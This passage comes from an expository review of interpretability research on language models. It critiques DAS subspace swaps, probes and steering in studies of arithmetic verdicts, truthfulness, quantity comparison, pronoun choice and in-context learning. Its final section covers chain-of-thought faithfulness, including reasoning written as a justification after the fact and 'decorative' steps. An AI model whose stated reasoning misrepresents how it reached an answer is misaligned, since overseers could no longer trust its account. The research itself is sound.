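Without recoding, h1 matches v and h2 doesn't. In the last two rows, the swapped coordinate is h2, the unread copy, but the algorithm still matches perfectly. In the third row, h1 − h2 stays at 0, so converting back changes h1 along with h2. In the fourth row, converting back turns the change in h2 into a change in h3, which never varies on real inputs.

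Both of these maps are linear and invertible, so linearity alone does not identify the coordinate that the network uses. DAS excludes both maps because it allows only rotations. But a rotation can still pick out the mean difference, half of which is the unread copy, or the illusory direction (0, 1, 1)/√2.

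## Studies of how language models reason

Researchers have used subspace measurements to study how language models check a sum, compare two lengths or decide which pronoun a sentence needs. In most of these studies, they train a subspace with distributed alignment search (DAS) and draw a conclusion about the model's reasoning. How far the conclusion holds depends on which inputs they used for training and whether they measured the model's own answers.

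### Checking arithmetic

*Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment*, an ICML 2026 paper, examines whether models represent the truth of an equation when they judge it correct or incorrect. The researchers applied DAS to three language models trained to follow instructions. They found a subspace that seemed to hold "arithmetic truth", because intervening on it could turn a model's wrong verdicts into right ones.

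They then trained two probes on this subspace and tested them on new equations. The probe for whether the equation was true did no better than chance, while the probe for the model's own verdict was always right. They conclude that the subspace encodes a bias in the model's predictions rather than whether the equation is true.

Both findings can be true because a swap only has to transfer a verdict from one run to another. Suppose a model wrongly accepts 17 + 25 = 43. If an experimenter swaps in the subspace from an equation that the model rejects, the model will correctly reject 17 + 25 = 43. The subspace doesn't need to contain anything about 17 + 25, because the experimenter already knew the right verdict and chose an equation with that verdict.

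Researchers can tell a subspace that holds a model's verdict from one that holds the truth only by using examples the model gets wrong. Suppose a model accepts 40 of 50 true equations and also 40 of 50 false ones. Its verdict is right for 50 of the 100 equations, so a subspace that holds only the verdict predicts the truth no better than chance. If the model were right 95% of the time, the same subspace would predict the truth with 95% accuracy and look like a representation of truth.

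Studies that leave out the model's mistakes cannot distinguish a subspace for the true value from one for the model's value, because the two values are always the same in the training data. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) examines verdicts on computer programs and trains DAS only on programs that the model judges correctly. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) studies sums presented as text and as images, and for one model, Ministral, it keeps only sums that the model answers correctly.

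Both papers make suitably limited claims. The code study presents its swaps as evidence that the subspace controls the verdict, not that the verdict is a good guide to correctness. *Beyond the Readout* found a 32-dimensional subspace in a late layer and describes its causal control as "moderate". It does not claim that this subspace is sufficient by itself or the only one that carries the answer.

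The chance-level probe result in the arithmetic study also does not rule out that the models represent the truth somewhere else. When the researchers asked the models to write out their reasoning before answering, the verdicts improved, and the improvement did not depend on the subspace. A subspace can therefore control a model's immediate answers without controlling those the model reaches step by step.

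### The toy network with mistakes

A small change to the toy network shows how the verdict can differ from the truth. Suppose the network sometimes misjudges the concept c, so that h1 now holds its guess g, while h2, which the output does not use, still holds the true value c. As before, h3 is 0 and the output is z = h1 + 2·h3. The base has g = c = −1, so z is −1 before any swap. The table shows z after a swap with each of three sources.

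| Swapped direction | Source: g = +1, c = +1 | Source: g = +1, c = −1 | Source: g = −1, c = +1 | The output follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | the guess |
| h2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | neither |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | a mixture of both |
| (0, 1, 1)/√2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | the truth |

In the first source, the guess is right, and three of the four directions give the same result. The two sources with mistakes make it possible to distinguish these three directions. Swapping h1 transfers the guess, as in the arithmetic study.

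The last direction is the illusory one from the earlier section on inflated effects. A probe can decode the true value from it perfectly, and swapping it makes the output follow the source input's true value even when the network's guess on that input was wrong. Yet this network never uses the true value on ordinary inputs. A subspace can therefore pass both the swap test and the probe test for truth without being part of how the network reaches its answer.

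### Correct and incorrect answers

*The Confidence Manifold* looks for a subspace that separates correct answers from incorrect ones and examines how many dimensions it has. It covers 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. The main dataset, TruthfulQA, has 817 questions about common misconceptions, each with correct and incorrect answers. The researchers gave the models a question with one of its answers and recorded the activation at the last token. Linear probes distinguished correct from incorrect answers with scores between 0.80 and 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

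They also asked Qwen2-7B whether each answer was correct. Its own judgement scored 0.48 on TruthfulQA, while a classifier that compared the activation with the average for each class scored 0.93. The two methods scored about the same on three other sets of questions. So for misconceptions, the activations contain information about correctness that the model's stated judgement does not reflect, which is the opposite of the arithmetic result.

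It is less clear whether this information is about correctness in general. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA averaged between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets. They scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on a fourth, HaluEval, where a probe trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99. The directions of the TruthfulQA and HaluEval probes were nearly perpendicular. For models with at least a billion parameters, training on several datasets raised the average on the first three to between 0.73 and 0.91.

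The researchers also checked whether the probe responds to style. Adding openings such as "To be precise" to the answers changed the activations in the subspace much less than correctness did. But the rest of each answer stayed the same, so the probe could still be responding to wording typical of misconceptions.

On multiple-choice questions, a detector for Qwen2-7B also scored lower on answers that the model chose itself (0.69) than on answers that the researchers supplied (0.96).

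#### How many dimensions?

The researchers used partial least squares to vary the size of the subspace. This method finds the direction with the highest covariance with the label, removes it, and repeats, so it can find more than one direction even when there are only two classes. Probes did best with 2 to 8 dimensions and worse with more. In GPT-2, the score fell from 0.76 with 3 dimensions to 0.62 with 32.

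Each larger subspace here contains the smaller ones, so the drop must come from overfitting. The peak therefore shows how many dimensions a probe can use well with this amount of data, which may be more or fewer than the model uses.

The study then adds three interventions, but only one of them affects the model's answers.

| Intervention | What the researchers scored | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | The model's own answers | The error rate changed by up to 10.0 percentage points |
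| Erasure | A probe's ability to detect correctness | Scores fell to about 0.5 |
| DAS | A classifier trained on saved activations | Scores peaked with 1 to 5 dimensions |

Erasure is designed to make probes fail, so the second result doesn't show whether the model needs the subspace. Another erasure method, iterative nullspace projection, left scores between 0.58 and 0.75 after 32 rounds. Correctness therefore remained partly readable after the method had removed many more than five directions, though the method can miss the direction most important to remove.

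*The Confidence Manifold* relies on DAS alone for its claim that the causal effect fits in at most five dimensions. But the test applied DAS to saved activations without running the language model, and the swaps had to change a classifier's prediction, so the five-dimension limit describes the classifier. The scores also vary little with the number of dimensions. For Llama-3.2-3B, the score was 0.943 with one dimension, 0.944 with three and 0.935 with 32.

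Steering gives better evidence about the model itself. The researchers used 200 questions to find a direction and tested it on the other 617. In Qwen2-7B, the error rate was 56% without steering, 61% with the strongest push towards incorrect answers and 52% with the strongest push towards correct ones. The table shows how many percentage points lower the error rate was with the strongest push towards correct answers than with the strongest push towards incorrect ones.

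| Model | Correctness direction | Random direction | Perpendicular direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 9.1 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 9.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.0 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3 | −1.9 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.4 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.8 | −3.1 | −4.5 |

With 617 questions, each of these differences has a standard error of up to about 2.8 points. The effect is clear in the first three models and weak in the last two. For Gemma, the paper reports a "specificity" of 7.3 points, which is the learned direction's effect minus the perpendicular direction's effect. Most of this comes from the perpendicular control, whose effect has the opposite sign.

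An answer counted as correct if it shared more words with the correct reference answers than with the incorrect ones. The results therefore support only the claim that one direction makes some models' answers somewhat more like the correct reference answers.

### Comparing quantities

*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) examines how seven models with 4 to 32 billion parameters answer questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" A model could convert both lengths to the same unit and compare them exactly, or rely on rough cues, such as which number is larger.

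If the numbers are r1 and r2 and the sizes of the units are s1 and s2, the correct answer depends on the sign of

margin = log(r1/r2) + log(s1/s2).

In the example, the difference between the numbers contributes 1.96 and the difference between the units contributes −2. The margin is −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly larger. The models were usually right when the margin was far from zero, but their accuracy fell sharply as the margin approached zero.

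To see what the models' preferences depend on, Sasaki and colleagues fitted linear regressions that predict how much more likely a model is to give one answer than the other. The table shows how much of the variance these regressions explain for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths. Close comparisons are those with a margin between −0.2 and 0.2, meaning the larger quantity is at most about 1.6 times the smaller.

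| What the regression uses | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The exact margin | 69% | 2% |
| Each quantity in a common unit | 69% | 4% |
| The sizes of the number and unit differences | 71% | 6% |
| Only which number and which unit is larger | 82% | 76% |

The 2% for the exact margin is weaker evidence than it seems. A perfect model that was equally confident in every answer would switch from one preference to the other at a margin of zero, and a straight line can't fit that jump. If the margins were spread evenly between −10 and 10, a line fitted to this model would explain only about 3% of the variance in close comparisons.

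The 76% in the last row is much stronger evidence that the model uses rough cues. In close comparisons with different metric units, the larger number always comes with the smaller unit, so these cues don't indicate which quantity is larger. The model's preferences still largely followed the cues, which would not happen if it compared the quantities exactly.

Sasaki and colleagues then used DAS to test whether the model represents the two differences. They trained a 512-dimensional subspace for each and swapped both at once, taking the number difference from one source and the unit difference from another. On 1,000 new swaps at the last token of the second quantity, IIA ranged from 0.88 to 0.96 across four layers and three training runs (chance is 0.50). Three other choices of variables, including one with each quantity expressed in a common unit, scored lower but still above chance.

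These swaps support the claim that the model handles the number difference and the unit difference separately. They aren't evidence that it combines them by rough rules, because the algorithm in the DAS test is the exact rule for comparing quantities, which adds the two differences and checks whether the sum is positive. The evidence for rough rules comes from the regressions and the pattern of errors. A better causal test would use swaps where the exact rule and a rule based only on rough cues predict different answers.

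The finding also applies only to models that answer immediately. In one example, a version of Qwen3-4B that writes out its reasoning converts 4.597 cm to 45.97 mm and correctly judges 46.431 mm to be larger.

### Choosing a pronoun

The comparison study tested different ways to solve one task against each other. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, asked whether several could operate in a model at once. Their task starts with a sentence such as "The technician thought that they had been having a bad day", may continue with sentences about a customer who is "she", and then asks for the technician's pronoun. They considered three mechanisms:

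- group binding, which retrieves the pronoun that the text gave the technician ("they");
- recency, which repeats the last pronoun in the text ("she");
- stereotype, which uses the pronoun most associated with the occupation ("he").

Only group binding gives the right answer in general. The three mechanisms often agree in ordinary text, so it may be unclear which one a successful swap changed. To separate them, Trinley and colleagues built three datasets of 14,400 examples, each designed to isolate one mechanism by making the other two agree in the source. For example, if the source says only that the technician thought "she" had been having a bad day, binding and recency both predict "she", while the stereotype predicts "he".

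The researchers used Boundless DAS, which also learns the size of the subspace, on six models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. At the best layer for each mechanism, IIA ranged from 0.60 to 1.00. They concluded that all three mechanisms exist as causal subspaces in these models.

A further test applied each trained subspace, unchanged, to all three datasets, and the results were less clear-cut. If the subspaces were specific, each should do best on the dataset that isolates its own mechanism. The table shows the number of models in which each subspace had the highest IIA.

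| Mechanism the dataset isolates | Recency subspace best | Stereotype subspace best | Group-binding subspace best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recency | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Stereotype | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Group binding | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The recency subspace is the best on the recency dataset in every model, but the group-binding subspace is never the best on the group-binding dataset. Trinley and colleagues acknowledge that group binding and stereotype behave like one overlapping subspace, while recency is distinct. A possible reason, suggested by their study of attention heads, is that group binding and stereotype share a route that copies an occupation and its pronoun together, while recency relies on a separate route that repeats words.

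This supports two separable mechanisms better than three. It also affects the conclusion about reasoning, because group binding is the mechanism that would show the model following the text. If its subspace can't be distinguished from the stereotype's, a successful swap doesn't show whether the model used group binding or the stereotype.

In the study, a mixture of the three mechanisms accounts for 91 to 99.5% of the models' predictions. To fit the mixture, the researchers copied the whole activation from the source, rather than only the trained subspaces, and recorded the probabilities of the three pronouns. The result shows that a weighted combination of the mechanisms can describe the models' behaviour, but it is not evidence that the DAS subspaces explain that behaviour.

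IIA values such as 0.60 are also hard to interpret without knowing what IIA an arbitrary swap would produce. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), a study of how models choose which part of a discourse to read a value from, measures this with a leakage baseline and a random subspace. It then reports only how much the learned subspace exceeds the leakage baseline.

### Learning a task from examples in the prompt

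Language models can work out a task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. Given "France: Paris" and "Italy: Rome", a model can complete "Japan:" with "Tokyo". Two studies from 2026 examine whether the model represents the task, or the concept it has to name, in a small subspace.

Tang and colleagues use the model described earlier, in which an input's coordinates z in the concept subspace determine its label and its other coordinates t don't. They fit the examples with ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights, and show that its prediction splits exactly into two parts:

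prediction = z·β + leakage.

Here β is the set of weights ridge regression would find from the concept coordinates alone. Leakage occurs when z and t happen to vary together in the examples. Suppose the label equals z and the examples (z, t) are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). With a very small penalty, the regression gives each coordinate a weight of about ½, so it predicts 0 for the input (1, −1), although the correct label is 1. If the examples are (1, 1) and (1, −1) instead, z gets nearly all the weight and the prediction is close to 1.

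Tang and colleagues prove that the error in β depends on the number of concept coordinates, not on the size of the whole space. If z and t are independent in general, leakage shrinks as the number of examples grows. They use this analysis to motivate the prediction that the information a model extracts about the task should be concentrated in a small subspace of its activations. They do not claim that the analysis shows how a transformer learns from examples.

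To test this, they gave Llama-3-8B prompts whose examples no longer had a consistent relation, which lowered its accuracy. They then replaced part of the activation in these runs with the same part from a run with an intact prompt. Replacing only the part in a subspace of 68 to 73 dimensions, out of 4,096, restored 78.8% of the lost accuracy, while replacing only the part outside the subspace restored none. For example, if accuracy had fallen from 90% to 10%, the subspace would have brought it back to 73%. Random subspaces of the same size and subspaces from other tasks had little effect. Qwen2.5-7B gave similar results.

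This is good evidence that the small subspace can restore most of the behaviour, but it doesn't show that the model doesn't use the complement. About a fifth of the accuracy is still missing, and the complement could contribute to it together with the subspace. Accuracy can also stay the same while the log odds of the right answer rise.

The subspace might carry an answer, such as "Paris", instead of the relation between a country and its capital, because Tang and colleagues estimated it using the output vectors of the correct answers. If the source asks about France and the base about Japan, for example, transferring the relation should give "Tokyo", while transferring the answer should give "Paris". Tang and colleagues report that swaps redirected predictions towards the source's relation. This supports their interpretation that the subspace carries the relation, to the extent that the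 source's own answer was not also correct for the base.

*Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a task where the model names a concept from a description, such as "moon" from "Earth's natural satellite". The concepts came from a set of 1,854 nameable objects. Llama 3.1 70B named 75% of them correctly after one example and 88% after 24.

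They found their subspace without labels. The main directions of variation changed quickly up to about layer 40 and then stayed similar. In each of the later layers, they searched for a set of directions that made the arrangement of concepts as similar as possible across those layers. The arrangement became more consistent across different sets of examples as the number of examples grew.

Xu and colleagues then tested the subspace in four ways:

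1. They corrupted the descriptions in the examples, the words in the examples or the final description, and restored only the subspace from an intact run.
2. They removed the subspace and kept the complement, to test whether the model needs it.
3. They kept the subspace and removed the complement, to test whether it is enough.
4. They took the difference between two concepts in one prompt, rotated it to fit another prompt's subspace, and added it there.

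The researchers measured the effects in log probabilities and used random subspaces of equal size as controls. They concluded that the subspace is central to the model's predictions and found that attention heads in early and middle layers help build it from the examples.

Random subspaces are a weak control here. A random r-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional activation space contains, on average, only r/d of the variance in the activations. If the concept subspace contains much more, replacing the activation's component in that subspace changes the activation much more, regardless of what the subspace represents. A control subspace with the same variance as the concept subspace would show how much of the effect comes from the size of the change.

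The fourth test is the most informative about how the model organises concepts. Xu and colleagues learn the rotation from some concepts and test it on others, so success requires the relations between concepts to carry over from one prompt to the next. The first three tests could succeed even if the subspace only held the word the model was about to produce. In late layers, that would show where the model stores its answer but not how it computed it.

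### Does written reasoning use the same concepts?

Many models generate a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. These steps may be a plausible justification for an answer the model had already computed, though readers often take them as an account of how it reached that answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to test this in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, using sparse autoencoder features, which they treat as concepts.

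They ran five models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters on mathematics, logic and science questions. Each model answered once directly and once after writing its reasoning. The researchers kept only questions where both answers agreed, and recorded which features were active at the position of the answer in each run. They then compared the two runs in three ways:

- the cosine similarity of the feature strengths;
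- the number of shared active features divided by the number active in either run;
- the total strength, in the run with reasoning, of the features active in the direct run, divided by their total strength in the direct run.

For example, suppose three features have strengths (3, 1, 0) in the direct run and (2, 0, 4) in the run with reasoning. The cosine similarity is 0.42. One of the three features is active in both runs, so the second measure is 0.33. The third measure is 2/4, or 0.50.

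None of these measures shows whether the shared features affect the answer. To test that, Wang and colleagues subtracted the shared features from the activation in the direct run and measured the fall in the answer's probability:

Δp = probability before removal − probability after removal.

Cosine similarity between the runs was generally fairly high, but it barely predicted Δp. Among cases with above-median similarity, 54% also had an above-median Δp, compared with the 50% expected if the two were unrelated. Similarly, *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) finds that sparse autoencoders and probes can separate concepts well by correlational measures, but that this does not predict whether steering one concept leaves the others unaffected.

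As a control, Wang and colleagues removed the same number of features that were active in only one run. This had almost no effect, even when they matched the size of the change to the activation. Removing extra features from the direct run along with the shared ones made little further difference. The shared features had almost as large an effect as the strongest features in the direct run, so they seem to include most of what matters for the answer at that position.

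The effect was generally largest in the middle to late layers. It was high across most layers in the Qwen3 models but concentrated in a few layers in Llama-3.1-8B. The written reasoning did not always mention the concepts behind the shared features that mattered most.

Wang and colleagues treat a large Δp as evidence that the written reasoning is faithful. The controls support only the narrower conclusion that the direct answer depends on features that are also active after the model has written its reasoning. Some of these shared features may represent the answer itself, since both runs end in the same answer. If a model chose option B immediately and then wrote an unrelated justification for it, the two runs would still share features for B, and removing them would lower B's probability.

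This ambiguity resembles the one in the arithmetic study, where a subspace that controlled the verdict did not contain the truth. An experimenter has to change the written steps to find out whether they matter. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) scores each step of a chain of thought by how much it affects the model's prediction, and calls steps with very little effect decorative. In one example, a model writes a correct check of its own work, but does not use it after the researchers perturb the reasoning, and gives a wrong answer. In another, the model uses the check and recovers the right answer.

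The same study found a direction in the activations related to whether a model uses a reasoning step. Steering along this direction could make a model correct its earlier mistakes and use checks that would otherwise have had no effect on its answer. As with other steering results, this shows that the direction can influence the model's behavior, but not that the model normally relies on it.
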